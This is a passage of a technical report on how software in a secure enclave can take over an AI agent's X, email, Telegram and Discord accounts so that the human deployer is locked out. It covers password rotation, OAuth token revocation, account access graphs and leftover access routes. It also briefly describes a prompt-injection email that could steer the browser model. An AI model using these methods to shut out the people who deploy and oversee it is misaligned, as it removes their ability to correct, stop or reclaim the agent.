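Marlin's software works through the settings pages using browser-use, a program in which a language model looks at each page and decides what to click or type. If X moves the password form, the model may still find it, whereas a fixed script would probably fail. But using a model makes the takeover harder to verify. Somebody who reads a script can work out which settings it will change, while a quote for Marlin's enclave can identify the program and its instructions but not what the model decided to click.

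The model also seems to run outside the enclave, since Marlin's *Integrate Twitter Agent Service into Your Enclave Application* tells the deployer to supply an OpenAI API key. If the software sends the model a new password, OpenAI receives it. The deployer may be able to read it too, if the OpenAI account that issued the key logs requests. The password manager 1Password avoids this problem in its integration with the AI model Claude. The model gets only an item's title, username and websites, and a browser extension receives the password over an encrypted channel.

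In *AI Browser Agents in Cyber Defence*, Mosciatti (2026) studied AI agents that rotate passwords through a browser, including the risk of prompt injection through the pages they read. A deployer controls the mailbox until the takeover starts, so they could leave an email there telling the model to add a backup address. The safest arrangement is probably to let the model navigate but have ordinary code generate the passwords, type them in and check the final settings.

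Marlin's guide also names the container image only as "latest". As with dstack, somebody could then replace the program without changing the manifest.

### Who can read the mailbox

In Marlin's earlier design, the operator opens the disposable mailbox in their own browser, so they can read it until it expires. X still has the address on file after that, because no step in the design changes the linked email. The deployer is locked out only if nobody can ever receive mail at that address again.

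The company that runs the mailbox service can always recreate the address, because it controls the domain. It might also reissue the address to a later customer by chance, or let a customer choose it. The deployer knows which address to ask for, and could reset the X password within minutes of getting it. A verifier would have to find out the service's policy on reusing addresses and trust the service to follow it.

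An expired mailbox may also make the agent lose its X account, even if the deployer does nothing. If X emails a code to confirm an unusual login, the agent can't read it.

Tuta is a better choice than Cock.li. Marlin selected it because customers can sign up without a backup email and the only recovery method is a phrase that the software can regenerate. Regenerating the phrase invalidates any copy the deployer kept. If the software saves the new phrase outside the mailbox, the agent would also have a second way into its account, which Cock.li doesn't offer.

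Any outside email provider receives X's messages before the agent does, so an employee there could copy a reset code as it arrived, even if the provider encrypts stored mail. The deployer is locked out only if they can't get help from someone at the provider.

Nous Research considered running a mail server in the enclave, which would remove the need for an email provider but make security depend on who controls the domain name. Suppose the agent's address is `agent@petrock.example`. To deliver a message, X's mail system looks up the domain's MX record, a public entry that names the server that receives its mail. Whoever manages the domain can point that record at their own server, request an X password reset, read the code and restore the record. The enclave's mail server never receives the message, so its logs contain nothing unusual.

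If the deployer registered the domain, they can do all this without touching the enclave. The agent could also take over the registrar account, but the registrar has its own password-reset process, which needs an email address on another domain. Somebody also has to keep paying for the domain, because if the registration lapses, the next buyer can receive the agent's reset messages.

The host operator may also be able to read mail sent to a server inside the enclave. Many mail servers send messages unencrypted if the receiving server doesn't seem to support encryption, and a host that controls the network traffic can hide the enclave's support for it. With an outside provider, the agent reads its mail over an encrypted web connection, which the host can't downgrade so easily. Running a mail server in the enclave is worthwhile only if the deployer has no control over the domain and the server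 refuses unencrypted mail. For most agents, a provider without account recovery options is simpler and probably safer.

### Random and derived passwords

TEE_HEE's software generated random passwords. Marlin's software fetches data from Marlin's key service, hashes it and uses the result as the password. Like dstack's key service, Marlin's returns the same key for the same path, so the software never has to store the password. Marlin also shows this behavior for a Solana wallet.

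The choice affects who can recover the password later. On dstack, the options compare as follows:

| Event | Random, in memory only | Random, on the encrypted disk | Derived from a key-service key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CVM restarts | Password lost | Password kept | Password kept |
| The disk is lost | No effect while the CVM runs | Lost at the next restart | Password kept |
| The owner approves a leaking version | It can't get the password | It can, if it starts on the agent's disk | It can compute the password |
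| Someone steals the root keys | They can't get the password | They also need a copy of the disk | They can compute the password |

Keeping a password only in memory gives the deployer the fewest opportunities to get it, but the agent can lose its accounts in a single power failure. Most developers are therefore left with the other two options.

A dishonest deployer can use a code update to steal a derived password more easily than a random one stored on disk. As with a derived wallet key, a version of the agent that leaks the password can compute it while the honest version keeps running. To read a random password from the disk, the leaking version has to replace the honest one, which at least interrupts the agent. Derivation makes more sense if the deployer can't approve new code, because the main remaining danger is then losing the machine.

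A leaked derived password is also harder to replace, because the same inputs always produce the same password. The developer can put a counter in the path, such as `accounts/x/2`, but then the software has to store the counter. Marlin seems to use one derived value as the password for both the mailbox and the X account. If so, an X employee who captured the password at login could also open the mailbox. Deriving each account's password from a different path would prevent this.

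Marlin says that the key service returns the same data as long as the credentials in the deployer's settings file don't change. A deployer who changes those credentials and restarts the enclave would therefore leave the agent with a new password that neither site accepts. The deployer still couldn't log in, but they could demand something in return for restoring the old credentials.

The AI agent Freysa passes secrets between versions in a way that could also work for random passwords. According to onchainlu's *Freysa*, the new version starts in its own enclave with fresh keys, and the running version checks its attestation before transferring its state. The new version gets the agent's secrets only if the old one sends them, so a deployer couldn't extract them by starting a second copy. But if the committee that authorises Freysa's updates approved a version that leaks secrets, the old version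 would still send it everything.

### When the takeover stops partway

A takeover changes two accounts at companies that haven't agreed to help, and it can fail between any two steps. The table shows who can use what after each kind of failure, assuming the new passwords are random and the X account was originally linked to a different email address.

| Failure | What the agent can use | What the deployer can use |
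|---|---|---|
| Crash after setting the mailbox password but before saving it | Nothing | The X account |
| CAPTCHA or security alarm at the X login | The mailbox | The X account |
| Crash after setting the X password but before saving it | The mailbox | X, through a reset message to the old email |
| Two-factor prompt after both passwords have changed | The mailbox | A login code for X, but no password |
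| Redesigned page that blocks steps 6 and 7 | Both accounts | X, through the old email, phone, apps or sessions |

The first failure is the worst for the agent because it permanently locks everyone out of a Cock.li mailbox. The software can avoid it by saving the new password to the encrypted disk before submitting it to the site. After a crash, it tries the new password, then the old one if that fails. A derived password gives the same protection without being saved, because the software can compute it again.

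Before the takeover begins, it also helps to link the X account to the mailbox that the software will control. If the software then lost the new X password, it could request a reset and read the message itself, and the deployer would have no old email address to use for a reset.

A deployer who is also the host operator can deliberately cause a crash by cutting the power or the network at a chosen moment, such as just after step 5. If the software requests its quote straight after resetting the X password, as Nous Research describes, the deployer could publish a valid quote even though the software never dealt with the phone number or the open sessions. It is safer to request the quote only after the last check.

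CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, can stop a headless browser at any login. If a person solves them, the software should send that person only an image of the puzzle and accept only an answer. Someone who can see and control the browser may be able to read the new password or change a setting.

Login alarms are more common because the agent logs in from a data centre the account has never used. AltLayer's *Troubleshooting guide* for people running ElizaOS agents lists suspicious login activity and two-factor authentication among the reasons an agent can't log in to X. If X emails a code, the agent can enter it, which is another reason to take over the mailbox first. If X requires a phone number, the deployer may have to supply one, which could let them back into the account.

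If only the agent has the password and only the deployer's phone has the secret that generates two-factor codes, neither can log in. AltLayer recommends turning two-factor authentication off because, it says, ElizaOS doesn't support it. Phala's *Developer Guide* for ElizaOS requires the deployer to copy the two-factor secret into the agent's settings, along with the password and login cookies. The agent can then log in, but the guide includes no step for replacing these credentials, so the deployer still has copies of them all. To lock the deployer out, the software has to turn two-factor authentication off or set up a new secret inside the enclave.

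A settings page redesign is most dangerous when the software doesn't detect it. A script might click a button that no longer saves the form, then record the password as changed. The software should confirm each password change by logging in with the new password and checking that the site rejects the old one.

X can also change its login rules without warning. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in late 2025 X blocked logins from modified versions of its app with a server-side change. Users had previously got around the problem by resetting their passwords in a web browser. The change targeted phone apps, but a similar one could stop a headless browser halfway through a takeover.

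### Later agents

Marlin's demonstration account, juliussalad88, is the only one publicly documented to have gone through this kind of takeover in 2025 and 2026. Marlin described it in a forum post on 4 April 2025. Other developers may have done the same without publishing the steps.

Even this account is a limited example, because no AI agent decides what it posts. Anyone can pay 0.0001 ETH to a contract on a test network, and the software posts whatever text they submit. The language model only operates the settings pages. Marlin's sample command also rents the enclave for just 60 minutes.

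Spore.fun, an experiment that Phala's team helped develop, might add more cases. Its ElizaOS agents issued their own cryptocurrencies and created new agents if the coins did well. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) write that each agent "generates its own X credentials inside the TEE". They count 13 descendants of the original agent, so there could be as many as 14 accounts. If an agent really opened its own account, there was no old password to replace, which would be better than taking over an existing one. But Hu and Rong don't explain how the agents passed X's sign-up checks or who controlled their mailboxes, so these accounts can't count as documented rotations.

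Other projects close to TEE_HEE avoided the problem by borrowing access. *TEE.CEO*, a hackathon project from November 2024, ran alongside TEE_HEE and used single-use permissions to post from other people's accounts. Fortress of TEE's *Autonomous Twitter Agent* describes a bot whose developer supplies an API key, although the bot uses NousFlash, which Phala lists among TEE_HEE's code.

Legal risk may be one reason so few developers have copied the method, which depends on automated username-and-password login. ElizaOS (2025) said it had deprecated this kind of login for X agents for legal rather than technical reasons, and that X's lawyers would get involved if it tried to maintain the feature.

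## OAuth tokens, API keys and developer accounts

Once TEE_HEE had its OAuth token, it posted through X's API every 30 minutes, according to Nous Research. A deployer who also had a token could post the same way without the new password, so changing the password locks them out only if they have no token and can't get one. Each token also belongs to an app registered with X, often by the deployer.

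### The OAuth flow with the enclave as client

People normally use OAuth to let somebody else's app act on their account. In an agent's enclave, the same software takes both roles. It logs in as the account's user and approves the request, then receives the token as the app, which OAuth calls the client. X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* describes the steps, which start with an address like this one (line breaks added):

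```
https://x.com/i/oauth2/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=<the app's public identifier>
  &redirect_uri=http://127.0.0.1:8080/callback
  &scope=tweet.read%20tweet.write%20users.read%20offline.access
  &state=<random string>
  &code_challenge=<hash of the code verifier>
  &code_challenge_method=S256
```

1. The software generates a random string called the code verifier and opens the address in its browser. The address contains only a hash of the verifier.
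2. X asks the user to log in and approve the request. The software enters the password it has set.
3. X redirects the browser to the callback address (`redirect_uri`) with an authorization code.
4. The software sends X the code and the verifier. If X has issued the app a client secret, the software sends that too.
5. X returns an access token, which the software attaches to each post. If the request included `offline.access`, X also returns a refresh token.
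6. When the access token expires, the software exchanges the refresh token for a new one without logging in again.

The table shows who sees each secret if the deployer registered the app. The lifetimes come from X's reference page of the same title.

| Secret | Who sees it | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Account password | Enclave, X | Until somebody changes it |
| Client secret | Deployer, enclave, X | Until the app's owner regenerates it |
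| Code verifier | Enclave, X | One login |
| Authorization code | Enclave, X, whoever runs the callback address | 30 seconds |
| Access token | Enclave, X | Two hours |
| Refresh token | Enclave, X | Until the user revokes access |

TEE_HEE's software ran the callback endpoint locally, so the authorization code didn't have to pass through the deployer's server. If the callback address belonged to the deployer, they would receive the code but couldn't exchange it without the verifier. That protection fails if the developer copies the verifier from X's example, which is the word "challenge", although X tells developers to use a random string in production. A deployer who received the code, knew the verifier and had the client secret could get a token in the 30 seconds before the code expired.

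A token allows only what its scopes cover. On X, the scope `tweet.write` lets an app post, and `dm.read` lets it read direct messages. X lists no scope that lets an app change the account's password or linked email address. A deployer with a leftover token could therefore post as the agent or read its messages, but probably couldn't take the account back.

### What the owner of the developer app can do

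An app has its own credentials, separate from the tokens of the accounts that use it. X's *Apps* lists an API key and secret for the older OAuth 1.0a protocol, a client ID and secret for OAuth 2.0, and a bearer token for reading public data. These identify the app but don't let it post from any account. The owner can also generate an access token and secret that let the app act on the owner's account.

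How much this matters depends on which X account owns the app. Owners manage their apps in X's *Developer Console*, which uses their ordinary X login. So if the agent's account owns the app, as in Marlin's design, the deployer has no obvious way back into it once the software has regenerated the tokens.

If the deployer's personal account owns the app, changing the agent's password doesn't affect the deployer's access to the console. They can then do the following:

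- **Regenerate the keys.** X invalidates the old ones and displays the new ones once, to the deployer. An agent that needs the client secret to refresh its access token would stop posting within about two hours.
- **Change the callback addresses.** X accepts only addresses on the app's list, so removing the agent's address prevents it from authorising the app again. Adding one of their own doesn't give the deployer a token, because somebody logged in to the agent's account would still have to approve a request that used it.
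- **Change the permissions or delete the app.** With OAuth 1.0a, users have to authorise the app again before new permissions take effect.
- **Stop paying.** X charges for API use from credits bought in advance.

The deployer apparently can't read the agent's token in the console. An older description by X mentions regenerating "the App owner's user Access Tokens" but no way to view those of other users. Twitter's *The app management dashboard*, also from before the current console, lists a single access token and secret that the owner can view, regenerate or revoke. An app can revoke a user's token on X only by submitting the token itself, so a deployer without it would have to use one of the blunter methods above.

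The owner of an X app can stop the agent from posting, but can't post as the agent with the app's credentials alone. In the flows X documents, a request on a user's behalf needs that user's token. X's *Authentication best practices* warns that someone with a developer's compromised keys could make requests on behalf of the app's authorised users, but "keys" there includes tokens as well as API keys.

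A client secret is meant to stop a thief from using a stolen refresh token, but it doesn't protect against a deployer who registered the app, because they already know the secret. X also offers app types, intended for phones and browsers, that rely on the code verifier and have no client secret. If the agent used one of these, the deployer couldn't stop it by regenerating the secret, but they could still delete the app.

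It's better for the software to create the app from the agent's account after the takeover, so that the deployer never sees the app's credentials. Sharing an existing app is a worse option, because X offers team management only to Enterprise customers and the deployer would remain an administrator. Either way, somebody has to buy the credits, so a deployer who has been paying for them could still cut the agent off by stopping.

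### What a password change does to existing tokens

Before the takeover, the deployer can authorise any number of apps on the agent's account and keep their tokens. Watson (2025), in *OAuth RT/Authorization Expiration*, notes that the OAuth 2.0 standard has no binding rules on when refresh tokens expire. Each platform decides whether these tokens survive a password change.

| Platform | Tokens after a password change | What the software should also do |
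|---|---|---|
| X | Apparently keep working | Revoke every connected app |
| Google | Tokens that cover mail stop working, with exceptions; some others survive | Remove connected apps, scripts and app passwords |
| GitHub | Apparently keep working | Revoke all credentials |
| Discord | Official help pages leave this unclear | Deauthorise every app |

X's current documentation doesn't directly state whether connected apps stay authorised after a password change, but most of the evidence suggests that they do. A developer FAQ from X lists two events that invalidate an access token, the user revoking the app and X suspending it. X's *How to reset a lost or forgotten password* says that a password change logs out the user's other sessions, but doesn't mention apps. When Twitter moved all apps to OAuth, it told users that "if you change your password, applications will continue to work."

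A deployer's token probably stays valid after a password change on X, so removing connected apps is also necessary. X's *Help with my compromised account* makes revoking third-party apps a separate step from changing the password. The only contrary evidence is a sentence near the end of that page, which says that "changing your password and/or revoking connections" will stop a misbehaving app, but it may refer to apps that log in with the password itself.

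The FAQ also states that access tokens don't expire. This conflicts with the two-hour limit and probably refers to OAuth 1.0a tokens. If so, an old OAuth 1.0a token is especially useful to a deployer because it works indefinitely without a refresh token.

The software should change the password, then revoke every app, and only then authorise its own. If it revoked the apps first, the deployer could log in with the old password and authorise another. It should revoke even the app it plans to use, because the deployer may have a token for that app from testing.

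Google goes further than X. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing the password revokes the access and refresh tokens that apps use to read mail. But Google exempts programs written in Apps Script, its scripting service, so a deployer could write one that forwards X's password-reset messages and keeps running after the agent takes over the mailbox. Google also exempts app passwords, which are separate passwords for individual programs. Mail connections that are already open can last until their access token expires, usually within an hour. According to Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid*, tokens that cover only the calendar also survive, but they wouldn't help anyone reset an X password.

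GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* doesn't include a password change among the many reasons it lists for a token to stop working, though it does include a year without use. GitHub directs users who have changed their password to separate instructions for deleting tokens. An agent with a GitHub account can revoke all its credentials at once through a setting, which is easier to script than removing apps one by one.

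Discord recommends that users with a compromised account reset the password and then review the authorised apps, which suggests that a reset doesn't remove them. NordVPN's *Discord account hacked* says that apps can keep some permissions after a password change. That is only a security vendor's guide, but removing the apps is sensible either way.

### Bots that have no password

Telegram and Discord bots log in with a token and have no password to change. Telegram warns developers that anyone with a bot's token has full control of the bot. The token comes from BotFather, Telegram's bot for managing other bots, and the person who created the bot can return to BotFather at any time. *Telegram Bots*, a developer guide on vikesh.me, shows that the owner can use BotFather to retrieve the current token, revoke it or transfer the bot to another user.

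Replacing a Telegram bot's token can't lock the owner out, because the owner can look up the new token in BotFather and use it while the agent continues to run. Followers would see messages from the usual bot and couldn't tell whether the owner or the agent had sent them.

Telegram's managed bots feature, which the company's *API changelog* dates to 3 April 2026, lets software replace a bot's token without a person's help. A person creates the bot and names a second bot as its manager, which can then fetch or replace the first bot's token. An agent could run the manager in its enclave, but Telegram's *Managed bots* says the first bot is still "fully owned by the user that created it", who can also manage it through BotFather.

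The manager receives a notice when a bot it manages gets a new token or a new owner, according to *ManagedBotUpdated* in the documentation for the python-telegram-bot programming library. Looking up the existing token doesn't appear to trigger a notice. If the deployer replaced the token, the agent could replace it again, and this could continue indefinitely. The manager is also a bot, and its owner can turn off its ability to manage others.

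The deployer is locked out of a Telegram bot only if the bot belongs to an account they don't control. The deployer could transfer the bot to a user account that the agent controls, but Telegram user accounts depend on phone numbers. If the deployer supplied the number, they may be able to receive a login code and take the bot back.

Discord offers a more practical route, because the account that owns the bot has an email address and a password. The software can take over the mailbox, then the account, and then reset the bot's token in the developer portal. It needs the owner's account because bots apparently can't reset their own tokens. A user asked Discord to let them do so in *Allow bots to reset their own bot token*, but other users objected that someone with a leaked token could then lock out the real bot.

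The takeover won't work if the deployer can still reach the app through a developer team. According to Discord, even team members with the Developer role, who can't manage the team, can reset the bot's token. Discord also doesn't allow an app to move back from a team to an individual, so the agent would have to become the team's owner and remove the deployer. Discord's *How to Transfer Ownership of a Developer Team* requires a request to Discord Support and the consent of the parties, so the software can't complete the handover by itself. A verifier would need to see the app's owner and the full list of team members, because a newly reset token doesn't prove who they are.

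### API keys that the deployer supplies

Agents also need keys for paid services, such as the language model. Phala's *Environment Variables* gives `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `TWITTER_API_KEY` as examples of settings that a deployer passes to a CVM. Encryption hides the values from Phala's server, but the deployer enters them and can keep copies. Terraform, a tool for automating deployments, also saves them unencrypted in a file on the deployer's side.

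For a lockout, the important question is what the deployer can do with each copy:

| Credential the deployer supplied | Can they act as the agent? | Can they cut its service? |
|---|---|---|
| X access token and secret for the agent's account, with the app's API key and secret | Yes, until the software revokes the token | Yes, if they own the app |
| X client secret or API key and secret alone | No | Yes, if they own the app |
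| Telegram or Discord bot token | Yes, and as the bot's owner they can get its replacement | Yes |
| API key for a hosted wallet such as Turnkey | Yes, within that key's permissions | Yes, if they administer the wallet |
| Language-model API key | No | Yes |
| Key for a service that answers blockchain queries | No | Yes |
| Password for a private container registry | No, if the manifest pins each image by its hash | Yes, at the next start |

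The software has to replace every credential marked "yes" in the middle column, and for bots it also has to take over the account that owns the bot. The deployer can keep the other credentials without breaking the lockout. A later section covers the separate issue of swapping a setting's value.

A deployer who can only cut off a service may still be able to stop an agent completely. Phala's start-up script logs in to the container registry before it downloads the agent's software, and it abandons the boot if the login fails. If the deployer cancels the registry password, the agent may keep running for months, but it won't start again after the machine restarts.

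The enclave can't lock the deployer out by requesting a new API key, because the deployer also controls the customer account that issues it. The software could take over that account through the account's email address, but the deployer could still cancel the payment card. An agent with its own wallet could open accounts with providers that accept cryptocurrency and pay them directly. It would then need enough money and providers willing to keep serving it.

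## Access a deployer can keep after the passwords change

Even after the software has changed both passwords and revoked every connected app, the deployer may still have a way in. They created the accounts, and before the handover they could have linked a second phone number, registered a passkey or set the mailbox to forward its messages. Changing the password usually leaves all of these in place. Some ways in pass through several accounts, so checking each account separately can miss them.

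### Account access graphs

A model called an account access graph helps to find these routes. Hammann, Crabb and colleagues (2022), in *I’m Surprised So Much Is Connected*, define it as a directed graph:

`G = (V, E, C), where E ⊆ V × V × C`

V is a set of nodes, which are accounts, devices and credentials. E is a set of arrows, each with a colour from the set C. An arrow from one node to another means that the first helps to unlock the second. If several arrows of the same colour lead to a node, a person needs all the nodes those arrows start from to unlock it. Arrows of different colours are alternative ways to unlock it. If an account requires a password and a code from a phone, the arrows from the password and the phone could both be blue. If a link sent by email also opens the account, the arrow from the email account would be red, and anyone who can read the email can get in without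 the password or the phone.

An account is only as secure as the easiest route into it. *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings on the Security* (2024) scores each route by its hardest step and each account by its easiest route. It gives recovery mailboxes the lowest score by default because examining every one wasn't practical. An outsider checking an agent should likewise assume the lowest security for any account they can't inspect.

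Suppose an agent's address is `agent@petrock.example`. The deployer registered the domain, linked their own phone number to the X account, and registered a developer app under their personal X account. Each line below is one way to get the item on the left, and "and" joins arrows of the same colour:

```
Posting as the agent  <-  X account
                      <-  open X session
                      <-  refresh token and client secret
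X account             <-  X password
                      <-  text messages to the linked phone number
                      <-  new mail to the agent's address
New mail              <-  mailbox
                      <-  domain
Mailbox               <-  mailbox password
Domain                <-  registrar account
Client secret         <-  developer app
```

You can find out what the deployer can reach by listing what they hold, adding any item for which they have everything on one line, and repeating with the longer list until nothing new turns up. If the final list includes the X account or the ability to post as the agent, the deployer isn't locked out.

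| What the deployer has | Before the takeover | After both passwords change | After the software also removes the phone, apps and sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and X passwords | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Open X session | Yes | No, if X logs out other sessions | No |
| Linked phone number | Yes | Yes | No longer linked |
| Refresh token | Yes | Yes | No longer works |
| Developer app and client secret | Yes | Yes | Yes, but they can't post without a token |
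| Domain, through the registrar account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Routes to the X account | Password, phone, mailbox, domain | Phone, domain | Domain |

The last column corresponds to TEE_HEE's takeover sequence, which would have left this deployer able to redirect the domain's mail and reset the X password. (TEE_HEE used a Cock.li address, so its deployer couldn't do this.) To close this route, the software would have to take over the registrar account or link the X account to an address at a domain the deployer doesn't manage. The first option adds the registrar account's recovery methods to the graph, so somebody has to repeat the search.

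Hammann and colleagues call an account's recovery method a backdoor if a particular attacker can get in through it but not through the ordinary login. They interviewed 20 people about their own accounts and found that the participants didn't know how the accounts were connected and underestimated the most critical ones. Even an honest deployer who lists the remaining ways in is therefore likely to miss some.

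A dishonest deployer can also add routes. *PyTac* (Cooper, 2024) describes a later version of these graphs that records who has access to each node and who could gain it, along with operations that change the graph during an attack. The deployer has full access until the takeover, so they can add any arrow the site permits. A verifier should list every kind of access the site supports and cross one out only if the agent's code removes it.

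Removing routes can also lock the agent out. Radomirović points out in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that people have lost crucial accounts and crypto wallets because of missing connections. An agent with one password and no recovery method runs the same risk.

### Accounts prepared before the handover

In *Pre-hijacked accounts*, Sudhodanan and Paverd (2022) studied attackers who set up an account before the victim starts using it. In a typical case, the attacker opens an account with the victim's email address. The victim later tries to sign up, finds the account already exists, resets its password and starts using the account, but the attacker still has another way in.

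Sudhodanan and Paverd tested 75 popular services between January and June 2021 and found at least 35 vulnerable to one or more of five attacks. Some of the attacks use single sign-on, in which a site accepts a login from another company, such as Google or Facebook, known as the identity provider. A deployer could adapt all five:

| Attack | Services vulnerable, of those with the necessary features | What a deployer would do |
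|---|---|---|
| Unexpired session | 19 of 74 | Stay logged in and run a script that keeps the session active |
| Classic-federated merge | 13 of 54 | Set a password on an account that the agent will enter only through single sign-on |
| Trojan identifier | 12 of 49 | Link their own phone number, second email address or single sign-on login |
| Unexpired email change | 11 of 72 | Request a change to their own address and confirm it after the handover |
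| Non-verifying identity provider | 1 of 3 | Link a login from a provider that never checked who owns the agent's email address |

A deployer has an easier job than the attackers in the study, who knew only the victim's email address and had to hope that the victim would ignore odd messages. Sudhodanan and Paverd's main remedy is for sites to verify an email address before anyone can use the account. That doesn't stop a deployer, who controlled the address when signing up.

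Their advice on password resets is more useful here. They recommend that a site sign out all other sessions, invalidate other login tokens, cancel pending email changes and ask the user which linked identities to keep. If a site doesn't do this, the agent's software has to do it through the settings pages.

The trojan identifier is probably the easiest to overlook. Sudhodanan and Paverd showed that an attacker could leave their own phone number on an Instagram account and later have a one-time login link texted to it. The password stays the same, so the victim can still log in and may notice nothing. A deployer could likewise read an agent's private messages while the agent kept posting. Instagram replied that users are responsible for checking their profiles for such identifiers.

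Attackers can also choose an email address that differs from the victim's by one letter or looks like the site's own. A language model reading the settings page might accept such an address, but ordinary code that compares every address with the one it set would reject it.

If the deployer leaves an email change pending, the confirmation link is already in their inbox when the takeover starts. At three of the 11 vulnerable services, the link worked only in a browser logged in to the victim's account, so the attacker had to trick the victim into opening it. An agent that opens links from strangers in the browser it uses for its own accounts could be tricked the same way. Dropbox displayed the pending change on the victim's page, where software could find and cancel it. If a site doesn't display pending changes, the agent can't be sure there are none until any old link would have expired.

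Some of these results are out of date. LinkedIn changed its default so that a new password ends other sessions, and Zoom fixed the flaws in its service. WordPress.com marked the reports about it "Not Applicable". Apart from five case studies, Sudhodanan and Paverd identify services only by type, so their results don't show how X performed.

For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) examined 111 leading websites using accounts they created between September 2024 and February 2025. Sites told users that all devices were logged out in only 8 of 96 password-change procedures, though other sites may do this without announcing it. The researchers partly rechecked the unexpired-session problem but didn't repeat the five attacks.

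### Ending single sign-on without ending the session

Removing a single sign-on login usually stops new logins, but it may not affect someone who is already logged in. Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, in *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On*, built a tool to test this. It logged in to websites through Facebook and saved their cookies, the data that keeps a browser logged in. It then withdrew each site's access at Facebook and tried the cookies again.

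Of 470 sites where the tool could tell whether the cookies worked, only 8 logged the user out because of the withdrawal, and another 60 did so because the cookies had expired. Ten days later, 318 sites still accepted the old cookies. Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement on a similar scale, so the proportions may have changed.

Suppose the deployer linked the agent's account on a site to their own Google login. The software can't cancel the link at Google because the deployer controls the Google account. It has to remove the link in the site's settings and then end all other sessions there. If the agent instead took over the Google account, changing the Google password would stop the deployer from starting new logins with it. But sessions the deployer had already opened at other sites might continue, so the software would have to end them at each site.

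The list of connected apps can also be incomplete. Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that while an app is in development mode, a setting its developer controls, it disappears from a Facebook user's list. Over 50 days, 41 apps changed this setting at least once. A deployer who owned an app could switch it to development mode just before the takeover, and software that removed only listed apps would miss it. The user could still withdraw access through Facebook's account-recovery procedure. X's list may not have this gap, but a verifier shouldn't assume that an empty list means no app has access.

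Ending a deployer's sessions may not lock them out if they have a token that can create new ones. Cooper used access graphs to model a reported attack in which someone with a stolen Google token could regenerate login cookies.

### How accurate the security pages are

Many sites have pages that list recent logins, active sessions or known devices. Software in an enclave could read such a page and report that no session remains except its own. The quote can identify the software that read the page, but the claim also depends on the site having listed every session.

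In *Account Security Interfaces*, Daffalla, Bohuk and colleagues (2023) tested the security pages at Google, Facebook, Apple and WhatsApp between August 2022 and February 2023. They began with 28 transcripts from a clinic that helps survivors of intimate partner violence. An abusive partner has often had access to the victim's devices and accounts, as a deployer has had to the agent's. One client found their husband's number listed as the recovery phone on a Google account.

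Daffalla and colleagues then acted as an intruder who could already log in. They used browser settings to change the reported device, a VPN to change the location, and the computer's clock to change the time. At all four services they could either hide a login or disguise it. Logging in to Apple's account-management site through a browser added no entry to the device list, even though it let them change the password and recovery settings. WhatsApp and two of Facebook's session lists removed an intruder's session once the intruder logged out.

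Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, rechecked these problems on 100 popular services between May 2024 and July 2025. They found no login records or notifications on 29 services. Of the 61 that described a login's device or location, 41 accepted false descriptions. Microsoft's activity log recorded logins to the account-management site but not to services such as Outlook, so the log might not show someone reading the agent's Outlook mail.

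X's login records were also inaccurate. The researchers had left two sessions active and ended three, but X's session list showed three active sessions. Two other X pages, "Account access history" and "Logged-in devices and apps", were empty. An extra session on the list does little harm because the software can end it. The empty pages are more worrying because software that relied on them would miss anyone else's login.

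The serious flaw for a lockout is that a session can still work without appearing on the list. Disguised sessions matter less. An abuse survivor may need to know which device belongs to whom, but an agent can end every session except its own, even if the deployer has disguised theirs. A session that disappears from the list when the deployer logs out no longer gives access, though the deployer could have used it earlier to add a passkey or a phone number.

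The software can test whether changing the password ends existing sessions, rather than relying only on the site's list of active sessions. Before the change, it can open a second session of its own and save the cookies. If they still work afterward, the deployer's probably do too. If they don't, that is better evidence that the deployer has been logged out than an empty list, although the site may treat sessions in its phone app differently.

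### Other access that can survive

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that can replace a password. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays on the deployer's device or in their password manager. The enclave can't change the private key, so to lock the deployer out it has to delete the public key from the site. Adding a passkey for the agent doesn't normally remove the deployer's.

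Backup codes and authenticator seeds (the secrets behind two-factor codes) usually provide only the second step of a login. A deployer who copied the seed can calculate the same codes as the agent, but normally still needs the new password. If they can also receive password-reset messages, they could set their own password and then enter a code. If the site requires a code after a reset, a new seed that exists only in the enclave would block the domain route in the earlier example. The software would also have to replace the backup codes, since an old one might work in place of a code from the new seed.

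Trusted devices can also weaken the second step. Daffalla and colleagues found that Google let a trusted device skip it. Google didn't list these devices, and users could only withdraw trust from all of them at once. Apple's trusted devices were those on which the user had already logged in with a password and a second factor, and these could help recover the account.

A deployer might also keep access to the agent's mailbox through app passwords or forwarding rules. The software should delete any app passwords, because changing the main password might not cancel them. A forwarding rule sends copies of incoming mail to another address without anyone logging in. The deployer could create one that forwards only messages from X and then deletes them, so that the agent never sees a reset code arrive. Sending a test message wouldn't reliably expose such a rule, because the test would come from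 a different sender.

Delegated access lets someone use the agent's account from their own account, without the agent's password. Some mail providers let a delegate read and send messages, and some social platforms let a delegate publish posts. A deployer who made their personal account a delegate would keep that access until the agent removed them.

Nous Research's list of steps for TEE_HEE doesn't include passkeys, backup codes, authenticator seeds, app passwords, forwarding rules or delegates. Some of these may not have been available on TEE_HEE's accounts, but a developer who uses the list with another provider has to check for each one.

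Software that removes all of this access has to work through many settings pages, any of which may change. The password manager Dashlane introduced automatic password changes in 2014, rebuilt the feature in 2021 and dropped it in 2022. According to Krause and colleagues, Dashlane found the feature complex and prone to breaking when sites changed their forms. An agent has to do more than Dashlane's feature did, but only for a few accounts, and it can stop and report a failure if it reaches an unexpected page.

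The software also can't prevent a platform's support staff from returning the account to a deployer who convinces them that it is theirs.

The table gives the usual position for software that is fully logged in to the agent's accounts. Individual sites differ.

| Access the deployer may have | Can the enclave remove it? | Can it confirm the removal? |
|---|---|---|
| Open sessions | Yes, if the site lets users end all other sessions | Partly, by testing a second session of its own |
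| Second email address or phone number | Usually | Partly, by reading the settings and checking where the site offers to send a reset code |
| Pending email change | Usually, if the site displays it | Only if the site displays it, or after the link expires |
| Linked single sign-on login | Usually, in the site's own settings | Only from the site's list of linked logins |
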